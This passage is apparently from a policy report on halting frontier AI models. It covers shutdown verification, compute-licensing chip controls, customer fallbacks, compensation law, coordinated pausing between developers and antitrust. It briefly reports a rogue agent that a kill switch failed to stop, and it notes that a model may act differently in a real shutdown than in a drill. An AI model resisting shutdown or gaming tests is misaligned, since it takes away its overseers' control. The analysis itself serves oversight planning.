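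Moving essential users to a fallback can be partly automatic. Since Fable 5 returned, Anthropic has redirected requests blocked by its safety filter to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). During a halt, a developer could redirect hospitals' requests to an older model in the same way, if the hospitals had already checked that it could do the work.

Finally, somebody must confirm that the model has stopped, because a shutdown can fail. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a startup that paused its testing after a kill switch failed to stop a rogue agent. The developer's own dashboard is weak evidence, since it may not cover copies running on a cloud partner's platform or programs that agents have left behind. An outsider could send test requests through every route that customers use and check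 that the agents' accounts no longer work.

### Weights that are already public

A developer can switch off only the copies it controls. Once it publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without permission or an internet connection. The developer can delete its download page and ask other sites to do the same, but it has no list of who kept a copy. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

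A commitment made after an open release therefore can't promise a service halt for that model. It can still cover later versions and any service the developer runs itself, and cloud providers could agree to stop hosting the model. In *Building an Off Switch for AI*, the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes a national register of AI models. Selling, buying or giving away an unregistered model would be illegal, and the government could remove a model from the register if it proved dangerous. Companies would check the register before using a model, much as employers check that a new worker has the right to work. Removing an open model from the register would probably end most legitimate business use of it and reduce the incentive to invest in a successor, but it wouldn't stop criminals from running copies on their own machines.

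For open models, the test before release matters most. If a dangerous model passes the hospital test by chance, the next test three months later will probably reveal the mistake. A company that hosts the model can then shut it down, but nobody can correct the mistake if the weights have been published. A commitment could reasonably require stronger evidence of safety before an open release than before a hosted one.

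Open models also reduce what a halt elsewhere can achieve. If a model that anyone can download gives the same dangerous advice, switching off the hospitals' model prevents very little harm. *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan, reports that most cybersecurity professionals see defensive AI as the only solution to the misuse of open models. A halt could then take AI tools away from defenders while attackers keep theirs. The June order, for instance, cut off Anthropic partners that were using Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity. An exemption for vetted defenders makes sense when the danger is misuse, but it would be reckless if the model itself had escaped control.

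### A pause button for computing power

None of this prevents a developer from training a more dangerous successor. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" to stop training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. They prefer this limit to a capability test because regulators can apply it before a model exists, and because tests miss dangers nobody has thought of.

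Better training methods would make any fixed limit on computing power less effective. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, a capability that requires the permitted maximum today would require only an eighth of it in three years. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the limit whenever a model uses less computing power than any previous model to reach a given score on a broad set of tests.

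The pause button would rely on chips that enforce limits on their own use, registers of chips and of the people who rent large numbers of them, and government controls on production and exports. Each part depends on the others, since a limit built into registered chips would not restrict a secret cluster of unregistered ones. This table lists the proposed chip controls, with 2024 estimates of how much research each still needed.

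| Control | How it works | Research needed | Main weak point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline licensing | A chip stops or slows down after a licensed amount of computing | Up to a year | Forged licences and tampering |
| Fixed sets | Chips can exchange data quickly only within a small group | Less than a year | Training spread across many groups |
| Tamper-proof caps | Secure hardware counts the computing behind a model and blocks any excess | Several years | Splitting one large run into smaller ones |
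| Model locking | Chips encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can run the model | One to five years | The developer can still misuse the model internally |

It already looks doubtful that fixed sets would work, because researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models across distant machines with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed and got similar results. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore recommend fixed sets only alongside controls on total computing power.

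Offline licensing is the most practical early option, because manufacturers could add it to existing chips through a software update. A regulator would pause training by refusing to renew licences, so the speed of the pause would depend on how long they last. If each licence covered 90 days of use and expiry dates were spread evenly over that period, half the chips would still be running after 45 days and the last would stop after 90. Weekly licences would stop every chip within seven days, but a breakdown at the licensing office could then do the same by accident.

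Licensing could also stop more than training, because the same chips can run models for customers. Unless a licence distinguishes between the two uses, a regulator that refused to renew it would eventually shut down the hospitals' model too, without any of the preparation that halting a service needs.

Governments would need to do a lot of preparation before they could use any of this. *Building the Pause Button*, published by PauseAI, a campaign group to which one of the paper's authors belongs, lists the main tasks. Somebody must write the chip software, and governments must force chip designers to adopt it. A licensing body must hold the cryptographic keys, and officials must find out where existing AI chips are. That last task grows with every chip sold, so it would make sense to start it early, even if governments never agree on a pause.

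### What customers can prepare

Customers first need to know what would stop working. Saul (2026), who manages a team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with security incidents, describes how to prepare in slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An organisation should list the accounts and access keys its AI system uses, trace where its data goes, and record how the system fails. It should then decide what it can isolate without breaking everything else.

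A hospital that did this might find that its billing contractor and its appointment service run on the same model as its records system. If its backup records service does too, shutting down that model would stop both the records system and its backup. Small organisations may be especially exposed. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security says they are more likely than large ones to depend on the same few frontier models.

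The easiest fallback is usually an older model from the same developer, but it won't help if the whole model family has the same fault or the developer has lost control of its systems. A rival's model avoids those problems but may share the original danger. In June, companies rushed to replace Fable 5 with other models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software vulnerabilities that had prompted the order. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, switching models did not remove the supposed danger, and some customers moved to suppliers that the US government would find harder to halt. A commitment triggered by a capability should therefore require somebody to test the likely substitutes against the same threshold.

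Rival models may also lack the capacity to take over a halted model's work. If the halted model did 40% of the work and its rivals did the rest, they would need two-thirds more computing power almost at once.

Going back to manual work avoids the model's dangers, but it becomes less practical as dependence on the model grows. Suppose each hospital that uses the model needs twenty extra clerks during a halt. If a dozen hospitals use it in March, a halt then would require 240 clerks. If three hundred use it by November, they would need 6,000 in the same week, and many of the people who once did the job would have moved on. Some work hardly has a manual version any more. In early testing that Anthropic publicised, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken its engineers more than two months. Stripe could postpone a job like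 that, but a hospital has to keep recording which drugs its patients have taken. Sorting tasks by how long they can wait would help decide where to send the scarce clerks.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act is a working model for such preparation. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm that uses an outside technology supplier for a critical function must have a documented and tested plan for leaving that supplier. It must identify alternatives, plan how to move its data, and be able to keep serving its clients. It must also keep a register of its technology contracts and consider, before signing one, whether the supplier would be hard to replace. A health ministry could require much the same of hospitals that use AI.

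But the Act mostly prepares firms to leave a supplier in an orderly way. Contracts for critical functions must include a transition period during which the old supplier continues the service, which a halted AI developer couldn't do. The exit plan would have to work within the 72 hours that the hospital agreement allows, or with no notice after an incident. It should also cover the case where the first-choice alternative has halted too.

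A failure in July 2024 shows how much damage an unprepared stop can do. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at roughly $500 million. Other big American airlines recovered sooner. Delta said that one of its crew-tracking tools couldn't process so many changes, a weak point that a good map of dependencies might have revealed. An AI halt would leave the computers themselves working, so the first day would probably be less chaotic, but the halt could last far longer than 78 minutes. The June suspension lasted 19 days (McCann, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*).

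### Drills and long halts

In AI exercises, people have mostly talked through a scenario. The first one run by the US federal government, in June 2024, brought together more than 50 experts for four hours to respond to a simulated security incident, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven two-hour games that the research organisation ran between June 2025 and April 2026, in which players acting as government officials faced a Chinese campaign to exploit public anger about AI. OpenAI says its teams also work through possible emergencies. Companies may have rehearsed shutdowns in private, but there seems to be no public account of anyone switching off a widely used AI service as a drill in 2025 or 2026.

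*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, proposes shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months and penalising companies that fail to comply. For individual organisations, Homeland Security News Wire recommends a smaller "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access and stopped all activity. The drill should include agents that work as a team. Even a successful drill is limited evidence of how a model that can recognise a test would behave in a real shutdown.

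A five-minute drill would show whether the switch works and whether the contact lists are up to date, but almost nothing about a halt that lasts for months. Suppose hospital staff working by hand can complete 90% of each day's records. Nobody would notice after five minutes, but after a week the backlog would be most of a day's work, and after 90 days it would be nine days' work, with tired staff and more patients arriving. The June suspension lasted longer than any drill would, but it mainly tested how quickly customers could change models, since other AI services stayed available. A better rehearsal would have one ward in each hospital work without AI for two weeks every year, with hospitals doing this at different times so that clerks could move between them.

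Hospitals may reasonably doubt that such preparation is worth its cost. In the earlier model, a halt costs 80 if the hospitals have kept their clerks and 160 if they haven't. If keeping the clerks costs 10 a year, it pays for itself only when the chance of a halt is above one in eight each year. That calculation assumes the halt would happen whether or not the hospitals had prepared. If the company would not go through with the halt when the hospitals were unprepared, and the released virus would cost the public 1,000, preparing replaces a loss of 1,000 with a loss of 80. Keeping the clerks is then worthwhile even if the chance of needing a halt is only just over 1% a year. The hospitals would see little of that benefit, so they will probably prepare too little unless somebody requires it or pays for it.

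Making halts less disruptive would also let regulators act on weaker evidence. But a network that is ready for a halt in March may not be ready by November, as clerks leave and new hospitals join. The agreement could address this by letting the company add hospitals only as fast as they pass the two-week test.

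## Who pays for a halt

Even hospitals that pass the two-week test would lose money in a real halt, and so would the developer, its investors and its suppliers. Without a prior agreement on how to share these losses, American law mostly leaves each party to bear its own. A commitment can shift the losses, but a promise of payment also affects how much people invest before any halt.

### Who loses and how much

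| | Service halt | Release halt | Training halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | Lose current sales and still owe most of their computing bills | Lose expected sales of the new model | Keep current sales but have nothing better to sell later |
| Investors | Shares fall at once | Shares fall if the model was important | Shares fall if the halt looks long |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Lose commissions and risk unpaid bills | Sell less extra capacity | Lose orders for new chips and data centres |
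| Customers | Lose a service they rely on | Keep what they have | Lose little at first |
| Workers | Some can't do their jobs, while others find work replacing the model | Few notice | Researchers and data-centre builders may lose work |

The developers' sales are the easiest loss to estimate. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, and OpenAI's was almost $50 billion in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). If both companies served no customers for six months, they would together lose about $65.5 billion in sales at those rates. Both rates are unaudited, and they aren't fully comparable because Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners such as Amazon and OpenAI doesn't. Anthropic pays these partners about 16% of what it earns through them, and they brought in half of its revenue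 in 2025. If that share hasn't changed, about $3 billion of the lost sales would have gone to the partners.

Growth could make the estimate too low. Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October alone, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). If it kept rising by that much every month, Anthropic would lose $55.5 billion in sales during a six-month halt instead of $40.5 billion. But if only Anthropic halted, many of its customers would switch to rivals, which would gain much of the revenue it lost.

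A company that stops serving customers also saves some of its costs, but Anthropic would save less than most because it has committed to much of its future spending in advance. El Cronista's *Anthropic Goes Public* puts its computing costs at 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, Anthropic must pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers however its business does. The roughly $900 billion in total commitments mentioned earlier probably includes contracts it could still cancel.

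If half of the $417 billion falls due evenly over the next four years, Anthropic would owe about $26 billion during a six-month halt. It raised $81.3 billion by selling shares in November, so it could probably survive one that long. In a longer halt, it might stop paying, and the losses would spread to its suppliers. Amazon and Google are especially exposed because they supply Anthropic, own shares in it and resell its models. Oracle similarly depends on OpenAI for about half of its backlog of computing orders, according to an analyst quoted in CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*.

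Investors' losses could look much larger. Anthropic was worth $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), so a 10% fall in its shares would erase $200 billion, about three times the two companies' lost sales. Adding the two figures would count some of the same losses twice, because a share price already reflects the profits investors expect from future sales.

Nobody has a good estimate of what customers would lose. OpenAI says its products reach more than a billion people a week and more than two million businesses, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*. What these customers pay is a poor measure of their potential loss. A hospital that pays $1 million a year for a model that saves it $4 million in wages would lose $3 million a year without it, and more if it couldn't hire enough clerks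 to do the work.

A training halt leaves current sales in place, at least at first. More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, so if it alone stopped training, customers might soon switch to newer models from other developers. If every leading developer stopped, customers would have nothing newer to switch to. Their preference for the latest model doesn't show that they would stop buying if no newer one came out for a year.

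### What American law would owe

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. But courts rarely order payment when the government restricts property to prevent harm. Virginia, for example, ordered landowners to cut down ornamental cedars because the trees carried a fungus that damaged nearby apple orchards. The owners received $100 towards the cost of felling and nothing for the trees, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928).

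A wartime case is closer to an AI halt. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to stop work so that miners and equipment could go to mines producing metals for the war. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing, partly because it had never taken possession of the mines.

The usual modern test comes from *Penn Central* (1978), in which New York City had refused to let a railway company build an office tower on top of Grand Central Terminal. The Court found no taking. It considered how badly the rule hurt the owner, how far it upset the expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government had taken. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court applied the same test to temporary bans. A planning agency had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months, and landowners argued that losing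 all use of their land for that long was automatically a taking. The Court disagreed, though it suggested that a ban lasting more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

Businesses that sued over closures during the Covid-19 pandemic mostly lost. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court relied on *Tahoe-Sierra* when it rejected one such claim in 2020. Landlords have had more success against eviction bans. In 2024 a federal appeals court let a group of them pursue a claim because the government had made them keep tenants who weren't paying.

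A developer would therefore probably get no compensation for a six-month halt of a dangerous model, because the loss would be severe but temporary and the purpose would be to prevent harm. Anthropic would also struggle to show that the halt had upset its expectations. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus warns investors that the government could again take action similar to the June restrictions. Publishing a trigger early would weaken such claims further, because anyone who invested afterwards would have known the terms.

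A developer would have a stronger claim to compensation if officials seized its model weights instead of ordering it to stop using them. In 2015 the Supreme Court required the government to pay farmers for raisins it had demanded from them. Companies may also try to extend this protection to information. Lawfare reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged a California law requiring developers to describe their training data, arguing that the state was taking its trade secrets without compensation.

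Customers have a weaker claim to compensation than developers. During the First World War, a company called Omnia had a contract to buy steel at a low price when the government requisitioned the mill's output. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government had taken the steel but not Omnia's contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. A hospital that loses the AI model that handles its records would be in much the same position, and might have to rely on its contract with the developer.

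A developer that expects no compensation has more reason to challenge the halt in court. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines how companies might challenge American restrictions on dangerous AI on the basis of free speech, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. A company that won on one of these grounds would get the halt lifted instead of being paid for it. Offering payment in return for a promise not to sue could therefore be worthwhile even where the law doesn't require compensation.

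### How Europe differs

The European Convention on Human Rights also protects property, and European courts ask whether a restriction strikes a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's. Compensation can be part of that balance even if the government hasn't taken the property. In 2016, Germany's Constitutional Court took a similar approach to the law that closed the country's nuclear plants after the Fukushima disaster. It upheld the closures but required the government to compensate companies for certain lost production rights and for some investments they made after the government extended the plants' lives in 2010. The government had reversed the extension only months later, and it eventually agreed to pay about €2.4 billion.

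Courts can still refuse owners compensation. In 2019 the Netherlands banned coal power from 2030 without a general compensation scheme, and in 2022 a court in The Hague rejected claims by the energy companies RWE and Uniper, finding that they could have foreseen such a measure and had been given time to adjust. A European AI developer that had relied on a government's assurance that no halt was coming would therefore have a much better claim than one the government had warned.

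### Why full compensation encourages overinvestment

Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build. It will earn 130 if there is no halt and nothing if there is one, and the chance of a halt is 30%. The expected earnings are 91, which is less than the cost, so nobody should build it. But if the government promises to replace all lost earnings, the builder gets 130 either way and goes ahead. On average, taxpayers then pay 39 and the builder gains 30, so society as a whole loses 9.

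*The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) analyses compensation for land that the government might need for a public project. If the government's decision to take the land doesn't depend on what owners have built, paying them nothing is efficient and paying them in full is not. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow, 1986) extends the argument to changes in law generally. Investors already bear the risk that customers will lose interest in a product, and Kaplow saw little reason for the government to treat the risk of a new rule differently. *Transition Policy* (Kaplow, 2003) gives the example of a product that might turn out to be harmful. If its makers expect to bear the losses from a ban, they'll invest less in it the more likely it is to be harmful, which is what the public should want.

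Adler's *Legal Transitions* summarises Kaplow's case against relief as applying where the new rule is itself desirable. A pause commitment will sometimes halt a safe model, and the risk of that loss discourages useful investment. One answer would be to compensate developers only when later tests show that the halt was a mistake. Developers would still bear the losses from halting dangerous models, and they would have a reason to help investigators find the truth. But the officials who ordered the halt would have a reason not to admit a mistake, so somebody else would have to decide whether it was one.

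Refusing to pay compensation doesn't always prevent overinvestment, however. Blume and colleagues found that when owners can influence the government's decision by what they build, neither full compensation nor none is generally efficient. Kaplow doubts that a single landowner can do much to change the route of a highway, but a leading AI developer has more influence over whether a halt happens. If it signs up three hundred hospitals, it makes a halt more disruptive and therefore less likely. It may therefore expand partly to protect itself, and paying it nothing would strengthen that motive.

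Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, reaches the more reassuring result that the compensation rule does not affect how much landowners invest. But in his model the landowners themselves authorise the government to acquire land. The public would authorise an AI halt, while a few developers would receive the compensation, so his result probably offers little reassurance about a halt.

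### How payment affects the government

Compensation is also supposed to make officials more careful. If the government ignores losses that it doesn't have to pay for, it will take too much property, and Blume and colleagues accept that some payment may then be needed to correct its incentives. Kaplow replies that the government doesn't collect the benefits of its decisions either. This objection is particularly strong for AI. A minister who had to pay $65.5 billion for a halt would see the whole sum in the budget, but the accounts wouldn't show the benefit of preventing the release of a virus. Full compensation from taxes could easily make officials too reluctant to act.

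The main attraction of compensation is that people who expect it have less reason to fight the halt. Kaplow gives the example of taxi owners who paid a lot for their licences and resist opening the trade to competitors. He warns that governments tend to compensate whoever has influence, and that they can buy off opposition to bad reforms as easily as to good ones. Companies will also lobby harder for privileges if they expect to be paid when they lose them. AI companies could use their influence to win compensation, so a government should settle the terms before it needs their cooperation.

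Fairness favours different recipients. Shapiro, in *Taking the Castle*, accepts that paying nothing encourages efficient investment but thinks it politically infeasible and undesirable, because people see it as the state crushing individual owners. People might well sympathise with a nurse who loses wages or a small clinic that can't send bills, but few would feel the same about a trillion-dollar company. Kaplow's economic analysis supports only part of this distinction. Shareholders can spread their money across many companies, so a large company needs little protection against risk. Individuals need more, but he argues that private insurance would usually protect them more efficiently than government relief, though he allows that flaws in the insurance market might change that conclusion.

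### Germany's coal exit

Germany's 2020 law to end coal power by 2038 is an example of a negotiated scheme. For lignite, a soft brown coal, the government agreed to pay the two main operators €4.35 billion (€2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG), and both gave up the right to sue over the closures. Owners of hard-coal plants instead competed in auctions, bidding the price at which they would close. The first auction, in 2020, allowed bids of up to €165,000 per megawatt of capacity. The winners accepted about €66,000 on average, so the government paid €317 million to close almost 4,800 megawatts. The maximum price fell in later rounds, and owners who waited too long risked having to close without compensation.

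The auctions showed how little some owners would accept, which negotiation over lignite could not do. In 2022 RWE agreed to close its remaining lignite plants by 2030, eight years early, without further compensation. That suggests the original payment was generous, although energy markets had changed in the meantime. The European Commission also did not approve RWE's share of the money under state aid rules until December 2023.

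The government set aside up to about €5 billion for older workers who would lose their jobs and up to €40 billion for coal regions, roughly ten times what it promised the lignite companies.

When Russia cut gas deliveries in 2022, Germany let coal plants that it had moved into reserve sell electricity again. One of them, Heyden, had won a payment in the first auction for agreeing to close. Several lignite units also returned that October and closed again in 2024. Keeping plants in reserve let the government respond to the gas shortage without abandoning the coal phase-out. An AI company could restart a saved model much faster, so a contract for a halt should specify who may order a restart and whether the company must then return part of its payment.

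The coal auctions would be harder to copy for AI. Many coal plants were old, and carbon prices were making them less profitable, whereas the leading AI companies expect to grow. There are also only a few such companies, and if a halt requires all of them to stop, each knows the government needs its agreement and can ask for almost any price.

### Designing a payment for an AI halt

Nobody seems to have published a worked-out compensation scheme for an AI pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could require companies to slow down today with little setup time, and that preparation would make this less costly. Somebody would still have to pay for a cheaper pause, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't settle who.

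The simplest design is a capped payment fixed in advance. Kaplow describes a version for floods in which the payment depends on the height of the water rather than each owner's damage, so owners still gain by protecting their buildings. A health ministry could likewise pay hospitals according to how many days the halt lasts. In the earlier example, a halt costs a hospital 160 if it is unprepared and 80 if it has kept its clerks. With a fixed payment of 80, prepared hospitals break even and unprepared ones lose 80, so keeping clerks saves a hospital as much as it would without compensation. Full reimbursement would remove that incentive, because it would also cover the extra 80 that unprepared hospitals lose.

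Capping compensation for developers limits what taxpayers owe and avoids rewarding developers for building more. But a fixed payment, like a fixed fine, will be too small to matter much to a company after several years of rapid growth. The payment must also stay below what the company would have earned. If a struggling developer would receive 60 for failing a test, and its model would have earned only 40 during the halt, it gains by failing.

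Paying developers only if they comply does more to make them obey a halt than to improve safety. A developer could lose part of the money for every hour it delays, and all of it if outsiders find a copy of its model still running. When one company's model triggers an industry-wide halt, it makes sense to pay only the other companies, since paying the one at fault would reward it for creating the danger. Withholding its payment could discourage companies from reporting their own incidents, so a company that reports promptly might keep part of the money.

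An industry-funded pool would spare taxpayers, and there is a fair argument for it. Kaplow stresses that changes in law create winners as well as losers, and when one developer halts alone, its rivals gain customers. But the pool would cover little of the developers' losses. A 1% levy on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue would raise about $1.3 billion a year at their current rates, so it would take fifty years to cover six months of their lost sales. It could do far more for customers. At $60,000 a year each, the 6,000 clerks that three hundred hospitals need would cost $180 million for six months, which the levy would raise in less than two months. Other customers would have claims too, so the pool would still need priorities, with hospitals ahead of advertising agencies.

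Private insurers can reward preparation with lower premiums. *Uncompensated Takings* describes scholars who would leave property owners to insure themselves against government action, partly because private insurers are better at discouraging reckless investment. Kaplow adds that government relief undermines such insurance. If the government pays half of every loss and insurers cover the rest, owners and insurers both ignore the government's half when deciding how much to invest.

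Insurers may not want this business, though. They can pay for a fire at one hospital with premiums from the others, but a halt would affect all three hundred at once. Existing policies may not cover a halt either. During the pandemic, most American courts held that ordinary business-interruption policies didn't cover closures, because the virus hadn't physically damaged the property. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of liabilities its insurance may not cover. A policy would have to name a halt order as a trigger for payment, and a government might need to cover losses above some limit.

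The best use of public money is probably aid to essential customers and to workers, paid at fixed rates from a pool that developers fund. This aid costs much less than replacing developers' sales and protects the people least able to spread their risks. It also removes one of the most persuasive objections to a halt, that patients would suffer. Developers would still resist, and it might be worth offering them a modest payment for prompt compliance if that also ended their lawsuits. Developers should fill the pool before any trigger occurs, so that the official who orders the halt doesn't have to ask a legislature for money that week.

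## Making a halt conditional on rivals halting too

A developer that halts alone can lose customers permanently, and a modest payment won't make up for that. If those customers move to a rival's equally dangerous model, the public may be no safer. Many proposals therefore make one developer's halt depend on others halting too, and some apply the same condition to states.

### A promise between two developers

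Suppose two developers must each choose whether to pause or race. Each cell of this table gives the first developer's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second pauses | Second races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first developer does better by racing, whatever the second does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the second pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the second races. The second developer faces the same choice, so both race and end up with 1, although both would prefer 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic ended its unilateral pledge to pause in February 2026, roughly because it feared the 0 that a developer gets by pausing while its rival races.

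If one developer promises to pause no matter what, the other races and gets a payoff of 4. Suppose the first instead promises to pause only if the other does, and each can see what the other is doing. The other developer then gets 3 if it pauses and 1 if it races, because its rival will race too, so it pauses. The threat to resume racing is credible because a developer whose rival is racing does better by racing as well.

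Real monitoring will miss some cheating. Let p be the chance that a developer catches a rival that secretly keeps working, and suppose both go back to racing if the rival is caught. The cheater then gets 4 with probability 1 − p and 1 with probability p, which averages 4 − 3p. If p is above one third, that is less than the 3 it would get by pausing honestly.

The threshold of one third is low partly because the model assumes that the honest developer, if it catches cheating, does so at once. If the cheater keeps its advantage for half of the pause before the other responds, p must exceed 67%. If it keeps the advantage for two thirds of the pause, even certain detection won't deter it. The threshold also rises to 78% if racing alone is worth 10, say because the winner gains a lasting lead. It rises to 67% if racing alone is still worth 4 but growing dependence on AI lowers the value of a joint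 pause from 3 to 2. If monitors wrongly report cheating in 10% of honest pauses, honesty is worth 2.8 on average, and the threshold rises from 33% to 40%.

Adding developers makes a pause more fragile. If five of them each have a 90% chance of keeping the promise, and their choices are independent, the chance that all five keep it is 59%. The model also treats developers as equals, but a company with a long lead might survive a pause that its rivals ignored. Some developers may also be less tempted to race than the payoffs in the table imply. A developer that fears losing control of its own AI might value racing alone at only 2. It would pause whenever it expected its rival to pause, so it would need reassurance but no penalty.

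The table's largest omission is the gains and losses of everyone but the rivals, including customers and possible victims, so it can't show whether a joint pause is good for the public. If "pause" meant "keep prices high", the same numbers would describe two companies tempted to undercut each other, and a monitored promise to keep prices high would be a cartel.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out in 2023 how developers might make such a promise. Their scheme has five steps:

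1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and holds back similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer secures the failed model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with help from outsiders.
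5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett's scheme combines a training halt, a release halt and at least a partial service halt. They suggest making the threshold for resuming stricter than the one for pausing, with harder and more varied tests. They expect the other developers to want to resume first.

These conditional commitments leave open which models count as "similar". Suppose a model used by hospitals fails because of the biology papers in its training data. A rival model of the same size trained without those papers may be harmless, while a much smaller one trained on them may be dangerous. A narrow definition would let rivals avoid the pause by making small design changes, and a broad one would halt safe models across the industry.

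Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who runs it.

| Version | Who notifies other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | The developer, by publishing its results | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The developer | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
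| Mutual auditor | An auditor that all of them hire | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

They think the law should eventually require pausing, but they see the mutual auditor as the best compromise between what would help and what could happen soon. Each developer would sign a separate contract with the same auditor. Because the auditor would already have access to every model, it would be more likely than a rival to catch a developer cheating.

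A contract is still a weak restraint if breaking it is profitable. Courts often order a company to pay damages rather than to do what it promised, so a developer could carry on and treat the damages as an expense. Alaga and Schuett propose tying penalties to revenue and making them large enough to prevent this. A developer could also show the auditor one model and release another. A cloud provider could prevent that by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights before and after release.

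Rivals could also use the trigger against each other. A developer in the lead might hold the others back by faking a failed test, and one that is behind might want a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett worry about both, and recommend transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers. It would also help if a developer's report of its own failure triggered a joint pause only after the auditor had reproduced the result.

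### Whether antitrust law allows it

Alaga and Schuett single out antitrust law as an obstacle. The Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union both prohibit agreements between competitors that restrict competition, and American courts might not accept public safety as a defence. Alaga and Schuett therefore suggest that developers make their commitments independently and have an auditor relay the test results, so that competitors never discuss their plans with each other.

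AI companies that make their pause commitments through separate contracts may still face antitrust claims, because American courts can treat parallel contracts with one intermediary as an agreement among competitors. In 2015 a federal appeals court found that Apple had organised a conspiracy among book publishers, partly through similar contracts with each of them. A promise to pause only if a rival pauses is also hard to present as an independent decision, because it looks like an offer that the rival accepts by pausing.

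American authorities have discussed the problem since then without solving it. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they had not replaced by mid-2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In September 2026 Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, responded that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption.

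Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. One precedent is a 2014 statement that companies can usually share technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Similar guidance might cover a warning that an AI model has failed a test. According to the Mondaq article, the 2014 approach probably would not cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Guidance binds only the agencies that issue it, so a customer or a smaller competitor could still sue.

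The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* likewise warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output, and that existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. Congress has considered a limited new exemption. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report on a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff to let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. As described, the proposal would protect the warning in Alaga and Schuett's third step but not the joint pause that follows.

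OpenAI says it doesn't need a waiver for the safety talks it has been holding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This is consistent with Amodei's request, since the talks appear to be about safety cooperation rather than a joint slowdown. By October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

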